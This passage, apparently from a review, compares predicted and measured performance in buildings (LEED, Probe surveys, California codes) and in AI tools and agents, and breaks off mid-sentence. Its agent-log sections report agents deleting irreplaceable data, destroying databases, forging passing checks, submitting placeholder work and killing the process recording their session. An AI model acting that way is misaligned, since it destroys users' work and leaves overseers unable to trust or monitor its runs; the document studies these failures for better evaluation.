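A gap can also appear when nothing has gone wrong. British compliance calculations cover "regulated" energy (heating, cooling, other fixed services and internal lighting) but leave out "unregulated" uses such as computers, servers and lifts. Suppose a compliance model correctly predicts 60 kWh per square metre for the regulated uses, and the tenant's equipment uses another 40. The meter will read 100, which is 67% more than the model predicted.

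Menezes and colleagues analysed a gap of this kind in a seven-storey office building in central London with four tenant companies. They studied only the electricity that tenants used for lighting, office equipment and catering. For one zone on the fourth floor, they built five models, progressively replacing standard assumptions with data from the building. Slides from a talk by Menezes, Cripps and colleagues (2012), *Predicted vs. Actual Energy Consumption of Non-Domestic Buildings*, give the inputs, shown here in watts per square metre.

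| Model | Lighting | Office equipment | Catering | Hours of use | Predicted electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | Left out | Left out | Standard | Less than a third of metered use |
| 2 | 11 | 15 | Left out | Standard | Far above model 1 |
| 3 | 13 | 11 | 0.3 | Standard | Close to model 2 |
| 4 | 13 | 11.5 | 1 | Standard | About 15% above model 3 |
| 5 | 13 | 11.5 | 1 | Observed | Within 3% of metered use |

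Model 1 is a typical compliance calculation. Adding 15 watts of equipment to 11 watts of lighting multiplies the load by about 2.4. If everything runs for the same hours, this raises the prediction from just under a third of metered use to at most about four-fifths. A large part of the gap therefore came from leaving out the equipment.

Models 2 and 3 give similar totals because two errors in model 2 partly cancelled. The installed lighting drew more power than the design had specified, while the rule of thumb for equipment was higher than the figure that replaced it. The last step, replacing standard hours with observed ones, also made a large difference. The standard profile did not include the high electricity use over lunch, which came from computers left on, or the jump at about eight in the evening, which probably came from the cleaners arriving.

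The 3% result is better evidence than a fit made after the fact, because the modellers had not seen the zone's annual total, although they knew the tenant's average use per square metre. The same method came within 6% in a second zone with a different tenant. But all the measurements for model 5 came from an occupied building. The result shows that known loads and hours account for the electricity use. Menezes and colleagues concede that a design team working for a developer with no tenant yet would know neither. They also left out heating and cooling, which depend on the weather and on how the building holds heat.

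The choice of model can change the answer just as much in those areas. In a Swiss residential building that researchers followed for two years, measured heating energy was 1% below the prediction of a detailed simulation and 81% above that of the national standard calculation. Odeh (2025), in *Mitigating the Building Energy Performance Gap*, ran a case study with identical inputs through several simulation programs and found that the size of the gap still varied substantially.

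### The dispute over LEED

Researchers can also compare a group of buildings with ordinary buildings instead of with the predictions made for them. The longest dispute over such a comparison concerns LEED, a certificate that the US Green Building Council awards for green features in a building's design. The council commissioned a study from the New Buildings Institute, a research organisation, which reported in 2008 that 121 certified buildings used 25 to 30% less energy than the national average.

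Critics objected that the New Buildings Institute had compared the median energy use of LEED-certified buildings with the mean for the national stock. A few very heavy users raise a mean much more than a median, so this made the certified buildings look better. In *Energy Performance of LEED for New Construction Buildings Frequently Asked Questions* (2015), the institute explained that it had weighed simplicity, consistency and credibility in presenting the data. When analysts compared the two means, the certified buildings used more energy than the national stock. But that comparison was biased against LEED because, as *Re-evaluation of the NBI LEED Energy Consumption Study* points out, the certified group had too many laboratories, which use a great deal of energy, and too few warehouses, which use little.

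In *Green Buildings* (2009), Guy Newsham and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council paired each of 100 certified buildings with a building from a national survey that was similar in activity, size, age and climate. On average, the certified buildings used 18 to 39% less energy per unit of floor area, depending on how strict the matching was. But 28 to 35% of them used more than the building they were paired with, and buildings with higher certification levels did not have lower measured use.

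John Scofield, a physicist at Oberlin College, reanalysed the 35 offices in that set. Scofield (2009), in *Do LEED-certified buildings save energy?*, objected to the way Newsham's team had averaged. If building j has floor area $A_j$ and uses energy $e_j$ per square metre, there are two ways to average N buildings:

$$\text{each building equal: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_j e_j \qquad\qquad \text{each square metre equal: } \frac{\sum_j A_j e_j}{\sum_j A_j}$$

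Suppose two certified offices, each of 1,000 m², use 100 kWh per square metre, and a third, of 20,000 m², uses 210. Each is paired with a conventional building that uses 200. If every building counts equally, the certified offices average 137 kWh per square metre, a saving of 32%. If every square metre counts equally, they average 200, and the saving is zero.

The real data showed a similar pattern. When buildings were weighted equally, the certified offices used about 214 kWh per square metre and their partners used 306, a 30% saving. When they were weighted by floor area, the figures were about 243 and 255, a statistically insignificant saving of 4%. Only 12 of the 35 certified offices did worse than their partners, but those 12 had 68% of the floor area. Scofield also included the fuel burned in power stations, which he approximated by counting each unit of electricity as three. On that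 measure, the 32 offices with fuel data showed a saving of 22% when weighted equally and 3% when weighted by floor area.

Scofield's weighting is the right one for finding out whether certification has cut total energy use. An owner who wants to know how a typical certified office compares with its neighbours has a reason to prefer the other weighting. Scofield's result is also much less precise than it looks, because ten buildings accounted for over half the energy in the 100-building set. A rough 95% interval for the offices, calculated from the published figures, runs from a saving of about 26% to an excess of about 17%. That is consistent with no effect, but also with most of the saving that Newsham found. In 2009 Scofield wrote that the data offered no evidence of a collective saving, which is fair. In testimony to the US Congress, *The Science Behind Green Building Rating Systems* (2012),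 Scofield said that certification "has not been useful" for reducing this kind of energy use, which is a stronger claim than the same data can support.

Using a different average cannot correct for self-selection. Owners volunteered the data, and nearly 80% of those eligible supplied none. Henry Gifford, a New York contractor, compared this to a voluntary breathalyser test beside a highway. Newsham acknowledged the same weakness. If owners of efficient buildings were more willing to take part, every estimate of the saving is too high.

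Better data became available when American cities began requiring building owners to disclose their energy use. *Energy and Greenhouse Gas Savings for LEED-Certified US Office Buildings* (Scofield, Brodnitz and Cornell, 2021) compared about 550 certified offices in ten cities with about 3,600 others. The certified offices used 11% less energy on site, and 7% less when power-station fuel was included. Both savings were statistically significant but well below the original 25 to 30%. The certified offices were also 26 years newer on average, so certification may not have caused the savings. The savings projected for individual buildings had almost no relation to those measured.

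Disclosing energy data has not ended the errors either. One analysis of the 2019 data for Washington, D.C. concluded that LEED-certified offices used more energy than others. *Another look at "2019 energy benchmarking data for LEED-certified buildings in Washington"* (2022) traces that conclusion to mistakes and finds that the certified offices used 14% less energy on site than the others.

### Blaming the occupants

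When a building uses more energy than predicted, engineers often blame the occupants. In *The Role of Occupants in Buildings’ Energy Performance Gap*, Mahdavi, Berger and colleagues (2021) set out to test the statement that there is no conclusive evidence that occupants cause most of this gap. They found 144 articles and graded each one gold if it contained measurements of both energy use and occupant behaviour, silver if it had only energy data, and bronze if it had no energy data.

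They concluded that the evidence does not adequately support occupants as a significant or exclusive cause. Many studies took occupant behaviour from standard assumptions or gave no details of it. About 60% gave no information on whether or how they had corrected for weather and other influences. Without such a correction, the effect of a cold winter can be mistaken for occupants' preference for warm rooms. In practice, analysts can end up attributing to "occupant behaviour" whatever the measured causes do not explain.

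Mahdavi and colleagues do not deny that occupants affect energy use, and simulations readily show that they can. A lack of evidence also doesn't rule out that occupants contribute to the gap between predicted and measured use. But the review is a reason to treat van Dronkelaar's range of 10 to 80% for occupant behaviour as only possible, and to ask for measurements before accepting any figure within it.

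The London office shows how hard it is to define occupant behaviour as a category. One tenant used 155 kWh per square metre a year and another used 90, although they had the same lighting design and similar equipment. The first company had its staff leave their computers on all night so that the IT department could install upgrades, while the other urged its staff to switch off. An engineer who attributed the difference to occupant behaviour would hide two management decisions, either of which could be changed with a single email. It is also debatable whether cleaners who work in the evening cause a gap between predicted and measured energy use, or whether the designer caused it by assuming the building would be empty.

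### Promised and realised results of AI tools

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison for AI. It reviews trials and outside validations in software and medicine and compares their results with what developers, vendors or users had expected. Several of the tools are not strictly agents, but hospitals and companies bought them based on predictions.

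The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals have used to warn of sepsis, is a clear example of a system that performed worse than predicted. Its developer had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but an outside validation covering 38,455 hospital stays found an AUC of 0.63. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the model's measured advantage over chance was at most half of what had been reported. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, it identified 33% of patients with sepsis.

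The 95% confidence interval runs only from 0.62 to 0.64, so chance probably doesn't explain the shortfall. Lobentanzer points to choices in the developer's evaluation that can inflate a score. The patients may also have differed, and early treatment may have made some correct warnings look false, as with the blood-pressure alarm. A second AUC from a different place does not distinguish between these explanations. The 0.63 also describes only the version that one health system ran, and a developer can retrain the model or a hospital can change the alert threshold.

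Definitions were as much of a problem for IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. IBM publicised that the system's recommendations agreed with those of a specialist panel in as many as 96% of lung cancer cases. A Korean study of colon cancer found 49% agreement, or 66% if treatments the system listed "for consideration" also counted. The two studies differed in cancer, country and definition of agreement, so the difference between 96% and 49% does not measure how far the system fell short of its forecast.

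AI note-taking tools listen to a medical appointment and draft the record. Microsoft advertised an average saving of five minutes per appointment for its product, DAX Copilot. Lobentanzer sets three studies beside such claims:

- A randomised trial at UCLA assigned 238 physicians to DAX, to a rival called Nabla or to their usual practice. Nabla cut the time spent in notes by 9.5% (95% interval 1.8 to 17.2%). DAX cut it by 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% saving to a 5.9% increase.
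- A study of 99 clinicians using DAX, matched with similar colleagues, found that documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient. Work on records after hours increased significantly.
- A before-and-after study of a third tool, Abridge, with 332 physicians found a saving of 57 seconds per note.

A five-minute saving would have eliminated nearly all of the 5.3 minutes in the matched study. The advertised figure must therefore include more than typing the note, or come from clinics with much more paperwork. As with a compliance model, part of the gap exists because the prediction and the measurement refer to different things.

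Part of the gap also comes from how often people use the tool. Physicians in the UCLA trial turned on their tool in only about a third of visits, and roughly 15% never used it. If Nabla had no effect on the other visits, a 9.5% average saving implies a saving of nearly 30% where doctors used it. This estimate is crude because doctors probably chose the visits that suited the tool. The hospital gets the average saving over all visits, however well the tool works when it is on. A tool that doctors leave off in two visits out of three may be badly designed, though its vendor might blame the doctors, as a building's designer might blame the occupants.

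Lobentanzer concludes that expectations systematically exceed results. The review's examples point that way. In METR's trial, for instance, programmers expected to work faster with AI but worked more slowly. But the review covers selected cases, including one in which programmers who used GitHub Copilot on a small, self-contained task finished 56% faster, while their own estimates of the gain averaged about 35%. Nobody has drawn a sample of AI deployments from which to calculate an average gap, so AI has no counterpart even to van Dronkelaar's 34%.

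### Stating the claim before reading the meter

Many of these disputes began because someone used data for a claim it could not support. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone who compares deployed AI systems should first write an "evaluation contract". The contract specifies the capability in question, the exposure (how many opportunities the system had to succeed or fail), the conditions to which the claim applies, how events enter the record, and who controls the data and chooses the comparison.

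Lin and colleagues use automated driving as their case study. Suppose company A reports 10 crashes over 1 million miles and company B reports 30 over 6 million. B has more crashes but a lower rate, 5 per million miles against A's 10. If B drives only in quiet suburbs and A in a crowded city centre, however, A may still be the safer of the two under the same conditions. American regulators collect crash reports to monitor incidents, but the reports do not include the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Waymo could compare its crashes with those of human drivers over 7.14 million miles because it had its own mileage records. It also had an interest in the result. Excluding the operator from such studies would often make a rigorous comparison impossible, so Lin and colleagues ask for transparency and independent replication.

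Applied to two of the disputes above, a contract might look like this:

| Item | LEED offices | AI note-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Certified offices together use less energy than other offices | The tool reduces the total time doctors spend on records |
| Exposure | All floor area, over a full year | All visits, with or without the tool |
| Scope | Every certified office in the named cities | The specialties and clinics in the study |
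| Capture | Utility readings under the same rules for both groups | Time in the records system, including evenings |
| Control | The city publishes the data, and outsiders can repeat the analysis | Researchers independent of the vendor choose the comparison |

A contract like the one for offices would have settled the argument about averages in advance and ruled out volunteered data. For slow failures, the most useful part of the proposal is that developers should decide which records to keep before deployment. If a company logs complaints about an agent but not the number or difficulty of its tasks, nobody can calculate a failure rate a year later. The proposal remains untested. Lin and colleagues call it conceptual, base it on one industry and leave open how well it would transfer to others.

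Even a comparison that met every item would show only the size of the gap. Suppose two hospitals buy a tool that is promised to save five minutes per visit, and each measures an average saving of 50 seconds. In one, the tool saves the full five minutes, but doctors use it in only one visit out of six. In the other, doctors use it in every visit, and it saves 50 seconds each time. The first hospital should find out why its doctors rarely use the tool, and the second should ask whether the tool is worth its price. A hospital has to check the usage logs or observe some appointments to learn which situation it is in.

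## Investigating individual buildings and agent runs

When a building misses its energy prediction, someone has to go inside to find out why. In the 1990s, a small team of British engineers and survey researchers began doing this for a series of recent buildings in a project called Probe (Post-occupancy Review of Buildings and their Engineering). They named the buildings in the published results.

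The idea came from the editorial board of Building Services Journal, a British engineering magazine that featured innovative buildings when they opened. The board wanted to know how these buildings worked in use. Bordass and Leaman (2004), in *Probe*, count twenty surveys that the magazine published between 1995 and 2002, typically two to five years after it first featured the building. Part of the delay was deliberate. Building Services Journal (1999) explained that a building needed at least two years of occupation to give owners a chance to fix early problems and to provide at least 12 months of representative energy data.

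### How a Probe survey worked

*Review of the Probe process* (Cohen, Standeven and colleagues, 1999) divides a survey into nine stages. The work up to the technical report typically took 20 person-days. After securing access, the team sent the manager a questionnaire about the building, its operation and its fuel use. They made this routine after struggling to get basic data in some early surveys. If a manager had not completed the form after a month and two reminders, the team withdrew, because such an organisation was unlikely to have the time or the records to support a survey.

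Investigators then visited twice, the second time with a list of gaps in their data. They also surveyed the occupants and broke down the energy use, and from the second series of surveys onwards they tested for air leakage. The designers and the occupier commented on the draft article, and the occupier had to approve it before the magazine could print it.

The energy breakdown followed a method that the engineers' professional institution published as TM22. Fuel bills give only totals, so the surveyor lists each kind of equipment, estimates its power and running hours, and adds up the results:

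$$E = \frac{1}{A}\sum_i P_i\,h_i$$

Here $A$ is the floor area, $P_i$ is the full power of item $i$, and $h_i$ is the number of hours at full power that would use as much energy as the item actually uses in a year. The surveyor compares the sum with the metered total and rechecks doubtful estimates until the two agree.

For example, one ventilation unit in the Elizabeth Fry Building, a university teaching building in Norwich, had 7 kW of fans and ran for the equivalent of 4,300 hours a year. The floor area was 3,130 m², so the unit used 7 × 4,300 / 3,130 = 9.6 kWh per square metre. People occupied the building for 2,500 hours a year, so a designer who assumed the fans ran only during those hours would have predicted 5.6 kWh per square metre. Most of the extra hours came from cooling the building on summer nights, as the design intended.

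Building Services Journal's *Elizabeth Fry Building* (1998) gives the full breakdown of electricity use for 1997.

| End use | kWh per square metre |
|---|---|
| Lighting | 26 |
| Fans, pumps and controls | 18 |
| Office equipment | 8 |
| Catering | 5 |
| Local water heaters | 1.7 |
| Electric panel heaters | 0.2 |
| Other | About 2 |
| Total | 61 |

The total was about 20% below the good-practice figure for academic buildings, so it didn't reveal that lighting was nearly double the figure for a good, simple office with individual rooms. Security staff switched the corridor lights on at the start of the day and off at the end, and lights stayed on in empty lecture rooms. The original specification included automatic switching, but it was later dropped.

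The parts of such a breakdown are less certain than the total. Probe buildings had few submeters, which measure one part of a building or one kind of equipment, and managers seldom read them. A surveyor who overestimates the lighting and underestimates the computers by the same amount will still get a total that matches the meter.

For the leakage test, technicians seal the ventilation plant, use a large fan to hold a pressure difference of 50 pascals between indoors and outdoors, and measure how much air the fan moves. The team added this test because it had found leaks in several early buildings. It tested seven of the eight buildings in the second series (one landlord refused permission), and only two met a reasonable standard. Just before handover, the Elizabeth Fry Building leaked 4.2 m³ per hour for each square metre of its outer surface. British offices built without an airtightness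 target averaged 21.8 in the same testers' measurements.

### What the meters showed

Bordass, Cohen and colleagues report in *Assessing building performance in use 3* that carbon dioxide emissions per square metre varied by a factor of six across the first 16 buildings. All but one were claimed to be energy efficient. The exception, the head office of the Cheltenham & Gloucester Building Society, used the least energy of the air-conditioned offices. Its owner had wanted a simple, standard building quickly, and its managers ran the boilers, chillers and pumps for much shorter hours than managers elsewhere.

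Most of the buildings used between 100 and 150 kWh of gas per square metre a year, mainly for heating, while British design estimates were often about 50 or less. Bordass and colleagues give the estimate as a general figure and do not compare each building's gas use with its own forecast. Heating therefore seems to have commonly used two or three times the estimate, but these figures do not show the performance gap for any one building.

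To compare different years, the team adjusted heating use to a standard winter, which raised the figures by 15% on average. Many gas bills contained estimated readings, so some of these adjustments were crude. The team had too little monthly data to adjust the figures for two buildings.

The five air-conditioned head offices used the most electricity. They also had longer hours, more computers and staff kitchens, so the difference can't be attributed to air conditioning alone. A closer comparison is between Gardner House, the air-conditioned office of a friendly society, and the Charities Aid Foundation's office, which combined opening windows with mechanical ventilation. The two were similar in size, occupancy and type of site, and the charity's office used about half as much energy. But Gardner House also leaked air badly, which would have raised its consumption whatever system it had.

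### How one fault leads to another

The leaks at Gardner House let heat out and also led the managers to run the ventilation system for longer. The system moved a modest amount of air and could not keep the leaky building comfortable in normal hours. It took all its air from outdoors and recovered no heat from the air it expelled, so each extra hour brought in more cold air to heat.

Suppose leaks add 10% to the heat a building needs per hour of operation, and its managers respond to staff complaints of cold by running the heating for 16 hours a day instead of 10. Heating use rises by a factor of 1.1 × 1.6 = 1.76. A designer who knows the leakage rate can calculate the 10%, but the rest of the increase depends on how managers respond to the complaints.

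In many of the buildings, systems defaulted to "on" and ran unless someone stopped them. Bordass, Cohen and Standeven (1999), in *Technical Review*, explain how this happened with the lighting at Tanfield House, a very large open-plan office in Edinburgh. All the corridor and toilet lights came on together whenever anyone was in the building. The main office lamps took so long to restart that staff could not switch them off if they might need them again. A small team cleaned the offices through the night, so the lights stayed on across floors up to 120 metres wide.

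Small loads mattered if they ran continuously. A computer room at a book distributor's office drew about 6.5 kW, including its cooling. That comes to about 57,000 kWh a year, or 59 kWh for each of the office's 962 square metres. The Elizabeth Fry Building used hardly more than that per square metre for all its electrical needs. At the Cheltenham & Gloucester headquarters, the ventilation plant for a quarter of the offices had to run all night because it also supplied two server rooms, until the managers disconnected those rooms from it.

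Controls that were supposed to save energy sometimes wasted it. Motion sensors at Gardner House turned on lights that nobody needed in private offices, and annoyed people in the open-plan areas so much that managers overrode them. Other sensors were supposed to dim the lamps in daylight, but light reflecting off the window blinds gave them false readings. Elsewhere, occupants lowered the blinds against glare, turned on the lights and left both that way. Staff complain when heating stops too early, but rarely when it runs too late. Falling energy prices in the 1990s also gave managers little reason to look for waste.

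Bordass and colleagues cite an award-winning office outside the series that used much more electricity than its designers had predicted. About half of the excess came from longer running hours and lower efficiency, and the other half came from kitchens, server rooms and similar items that the estimate had left out.

### The Elizabeth Fry Building

The University of East Anglia moved into the Elizabeth Fry Building in January 1995. The building has thick insulation, triple glazing and hollow concrete floors. Fans blow the ventilation air through the hollows, so the concrete stores warmth in winter and cool night air chills it in summer. The building's temperature changes over days instead of hours, so by the time someone complains of the cold, it is too late to correct it quickly.

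Cost cutting at the start of the project had removed the interface that would have shown staff what the controls were doing. The temperature sensors were also near the concrete's air inlets, although the design called for them near the outlets. A sensor near an inlet would probably register the temperature of the incoming air more than that of the concrete. Neither problem was obvious to people in the building.

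Monitoring revealed the faults. Staff read the meters every week from the start, and outside researchers recorded energy use and indoor conditions from January 1996 to August 1997. The university then connected the building to its campus-wide control system and simplified the rules. Under the new rules, the heating came on only if the concrete fell below 21.5°C. At night, the fans cooled the concrete if it was above 23°C and the outdoor air was at least two degrees cooler. Staff also learned that the original practice of boosting the heat overnight in winter was seldom necessary, because the ventilation expelled the surplus the next day.

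Gas use for heating, adjusted for weather, fell from 73 kWh per square metre in 1995 to 53 in 1996 and 33 in 1997. Occupants also rated the building among the most comfortable that the survey researchers had studied. Yet even before the repairs, it had used less gas than the good-practice benchmarks. An owner who investigated only buildings that missed a benchmark would have left this building's faults in place, and it would have gone on using about twice as much gas as it needed.

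Comparing one building before and after a repair cannot rule out other causes. For example, more people and equipment give off more heat, which reduces the need for heating. But electricity use rose by only about 3 kWh per square metre between 1995 and 1997, so extra equipment cannot explain much of a 40 kWh fall. The new controls probably account for most of it.

In *Test of time*, Bunn and Bordass (2012) returned to the building more than a decade later. Its emissions in 2010 were still low compared with those of similar buildings, but energy use for heating and hot water had risen, mainly because the hot water now ran 24 hours a day and the building had gained some extra electric heaters.

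They also report a third leakage test, which shows how much a physical measurement can depend on the procedure. Measured leakage rose from 4.2 in 1994 to 6.5 in 1998, then fell to 5.3 in 2011, even though some window seals had begun to deteriorate. By then the university had removed a kitchen and its ventilation plant. The testers also suspected that they had sealed off some of the other plant less thoroughly in 1998.

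### Willing owners and good buildings

Probe is better evidence of how faults arise than of how common they are. The magazine chose the buildings because they were interesting, and *Strategic conclusions* (Bordass, Leaman and Ruyssevelt, 1999) describes them as well designed and well managed. Owners also had to agree to take part. Cohen and colleagues thought an organisation unable to complete a questionnaire was unlikely to be running an energy-efficient building, so the rule about withdrawing probably excluded some of the worst cases.

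This selection could bias the findings in either direction. Ordinary buildings with less capable managers may waste more energy than the Probe buildings did. But buildings that a magazine chooses for their innovation will also have more unfamiliar equipment, and an ordinary office with radiators and wall switches may have fewer control problems.

The surveys also had no control group. They can show that lights stayed on all night at Tanfield House, and why, but not how much energy a different lighting design would have saved. The same few experienced surveyors diagnosed most of the buildings, and after seeing systems default to "on" in several, they may have been quicker to find that pattern in the next.

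Some readers said Probe had told them little that was new. Bordass and colleagues asked in reply why, if so, the industry had not improved faster. Only a few owners acted on what the surveyors had found. At Tanfield House, for example, the managers brought forward several energy-saving measures, including more efficient fan drives.

### Reading an agent's run step by step

An AI agent's final score is like a building's annual meter reading, and an investigator can read the agent's trajectory to learn what produced the score. Salman Rahman and colleagues analysed 2,518 runs this way in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Agents worked in a computer terminal in 1,851 runs, repaired software in 565 and analysed biological data in 102.

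Each step consists of the agent's reasoning, its action and the response it received. A step counted as a mistake only if it met three conditions:

- The agent committed itself to a decision, and did not merely read something.
- The decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point.
- The decision led away from any path that could still solve the task.

Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run. Their agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

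An AI model then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the terminal and software runs using a list of 88 failure types, of which 78 occurred. A second model's labels agreed reasonably well with the first's on the ten families of failure (0.66) but poorly on the individual types (0.30), so the family totals are more trustworthy than the count for any single type.

As in the Probe buildings, the most frequent faults were often consequences of other faults. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands or repeated attempts, made up 45% of all mistakes, but the AI judge traced about two-thirds of them to an earlier error. Reasoning errors, such as a false assumption about the software, made up only 11%, but 69% of them started a new problem. A developer who only counted mistakes would work on the faulty actions before the errors that led to most of them, which would be like shortening the fan hours at Gardner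 House without sealing the leaks.

Feedback from the environment seems to matter more than whether the agent notices its own mistake. In software tasks, agents solved the task in 76% of the runs where they made a mistake, whether or not they acknowledged it in their reasoning. In terminal tasks, they succeeded in 18% of such runs when they acknowledged the mistake and 16% when they did not. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to software tests, which show an agent that something is broken and later confirm the repair. The two kinds of task also differ in other ways, and the researchers treat this result as provisional.

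### Damage in runs that passed

A run can pass and still do harm. In one case, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Weeks of computation were lost, but the agent finished the project and the run counted as solved.

Rahman and colleagues searched all the runs for unsafe actions, first by keyword and then with AI judges. One judge flagged 65 actions, most of which overwrote files, deleted data or destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Other agents faked success by submitting placeholder work or forging a passing check.

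Of the about 1,150 runs that counted as solved (a total inferred from the study's figures), between 3 and 14 included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which AI judge assessed them. At that rate of 0.3 to 1.2%, 10,000 solved runs would include roughly 26 to 122 with such damage. Real workplaces could differ in either direction, since they contain more valuable data than a test environment but may also restrict what an agent can delete.

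One agent killed the process that was recording its session, and the task still counted as solved. A building's manager may neglect a meter, but an agent with enough access can stop the recording itself while it works. Developers therefore need to run the recorder where the agent cannot access it.

The step-by-step method works less well when a failure has no clear starting point. In 588 runs, or 43% of those that failed, the annotators found a series of weak choices rather than a single decisive mistake. An office can similarly waste energy through many small loads without any major fault.

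### Faults in the test itself

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "log analysis" to mean the systematic study of everything an agent received, did and produced. They argue that a score alone cannot show whether the agent has the ability being tested, whether that ability would be useful in practice, or whether the agent would be safe to deploy. For example, an agent may pass a programming test by finding the finished repair in the project's stored history, or fail because of a fault in the test, such as a tool the tester forgot to provide.

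Their case study is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers. The agent must follow a policy document and look up or change bookings in a database. The usual score is the share of tasks the agent completes in every one of five attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would succeed in all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

Kirgis and colleagues examined runs by 13 models, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. An AI judge read the full logs and the official answers, and the researchers checked each question by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had official answers that contradicted the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

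Without these tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only (50 × 20.8 − 25 × 40.0) / 25 = 1.6% on the removed tasks. Removing tasks because agents fail them will raise any score, so the result depends on the manual checks being accurate. If the researchers mistook a few hard but valid tasks for faulty ones, the corrected score is too high. But another team had already found many of the same faults, so it is unlikely that most of them are mistakes.

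The logs also revealed differences between agents with similar scores. On 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent for an exception to the rules. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had roughly equal overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. This difference matters to an airline because an agent that fails by giving money away costs more than one that fails by asking the customer to call back. The ratio is imprecise because it is based on only 13 tasks.

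### How much to trust the readers of logs

Reading agent logs and surveying buildings are both limited by how many people can do the work. *Review of the Probe process* describes a method developed by highly experienced surveyors, and few organisations could hire such people for every building. Agents produce far more runs than people can read, so most log analysis relies on AI judges.

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that these judges bring back the errors log analysis was supposed to remove. They reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than completing a long task. They also recommend four precautions:

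- Decide first which inference the analysis will test.
- Check that the log contains the instructions and other context the judge needs.
- Compare the judge's labels with those of people, preferably on runs that nobody used to write the labelling rules.
- Measure how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs, and avoid causal claims without an experiment.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) likewise starts by defining the purpose, and distinguishes testing whether an agent can solve a problem from checking whether the test worked as intended. The purpose affects which errors matter. An investigator looking for deleted databases can discard false alarms by hand, so the judge should miss as few cases as possible. Missed cases and false alarms both matter when estimating whether a habit makes failure more likely.

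Rahman and colleagues' results support the advice to ask narrow questions. They asked six large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in a run. The best located it in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. Accepting answers within three steps of the mistake raised the best results to about half. Newer models may do better, but "where did this run first go wrong?" is a much broader question than "did the agent issue a refund against the rules?"

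Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on the human labels, and it located first mistakes better than the large models did. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on one terminal benchmark and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software benchmark.

Another objection is that only outcomes matter, so a shortcut that works is a success. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. An agent that copied a repair from the project's history will have nothing to copy when it meets a new fault. Their answer is persuasive for tests before release, but in a real deployment a customer may reasonably accept an unexpected method if it does no damage.

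### Harm after the last step

A log records nothing that happens after the run ends, so even a careful reader can miss later consequences. Suppose a company asks an agent to free up storage, and the agent cuts the time the company keeps old emails from seven years to one. This solves the storage problem, and the log contains no errors and shows only sensible steps. Two years later, a court asks for emails that no longer exist. A reviewer who knew the company's legal duties might have objected at the time of the change.

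The definition of a mistake can make such cases harder to find. Rahman and colleagues counted a step as a mistake if it was wrong on the evidence available and led away from a solution. An action that solves the task but harms something else can therefore be labelled "correct", and 54% of the 65 unsafe actions occurred in steps with that label. Their separate safety search could find these actions because the damage occurred during the run. Neither method would detect a clerk who gradually stops checking an agent's payments, because the clerk's behaviour is not in the agent's log.

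Probe's surveyors had the opposite difficulty. They arrived years after handover and could see how people used a building, but sometimes had poor records of its design. One London office had stood empty for so long after completion that many of its design records were missing. Agent developers can avoid that loss if they store each run's log with a list of the files, settings and records the run changed. If someone later discovers that an agent swapped the day and month in a customer's renewal date, the company can identify the run responsible and check every other date the agent wrote during it.

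## Natural experiments and studies of adoption over time

The Probe surveys had no control group, but a change in the law can sometimes create one. If a state tightens its building rules, houses finished shortly before and after the change may differ little except in the rules their builders followed. Software projects that adopt an AI agent in different months can also serve as controls for one another. Researchers don't randomly assign these houses or projects, so they have to work out how else the groups differ and account for those differences, either statistically or by choosing a closer comparison.

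### California's codes and the 80% projection

In 1978 California introduced building energy codes, which set minimum standards for features of new houses such as insulation and windows. The California Energy Commission wrote in 1979 of cutting electricity and gas use in typical buildings constructed after 1990 by at least 80%. A 1980 analysis projected a saving of 77% for a detached house in Sacramento, at an extra construction cost of about $8,000, when the median Californian home cost $80,000. The projected saving averaged 75% across 16 regions.

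The projection compares a house that follows the code with a "business as usual" house, for which the analysis listed no spending on insulation. If builders would have installed some insulation without the code, the projection overstated the saving from the start. Meter readings can't settle this directly, because nobody built the same house both with and without the code.

*How Much Energy Do Building Energy Codes Save?* (Levinson, 2016) tries to estimate the savings using energy bills. Without any adjustment, recently built houses in California use a third less gas than old ones but 50% more electricity. The newer houses are also larger, have more occupants and are more often in hotter parts of the state.

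### Levinson's three comparisons

Levinson first used a regression to estimate how energy use differed between houses built in different periods but alike in other recorded respects. The data came from about 14,000 detached houses surveyed in 2003 and 2009, and the regression adjusted for factors including floor area, income, the number of residents and how long they had lived there. A regression can adjust only for recorded differences. For example, people who like a cold house in August may seek out well-insulated homes, and the survey did not ask about that preference.

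The second comparison used the weather, measured in cooling degree-days. A day's cooling degree-days are the number of degrees by which its average temperature exceeds 65°F (about 18°C), so ten days averaging 75°F add up to 100. If the codes work, electricity use should rise less in newer houses than in older ones when a month is unusually hot. Differences in appliances such as televisions matter less here, because they use about the same power in any weather. Trees could still affect the comparison, because older houses may have taller ones and shade reduces the need for air conditioning.

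For the third comparison Levinson turned to a national survey and used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest:

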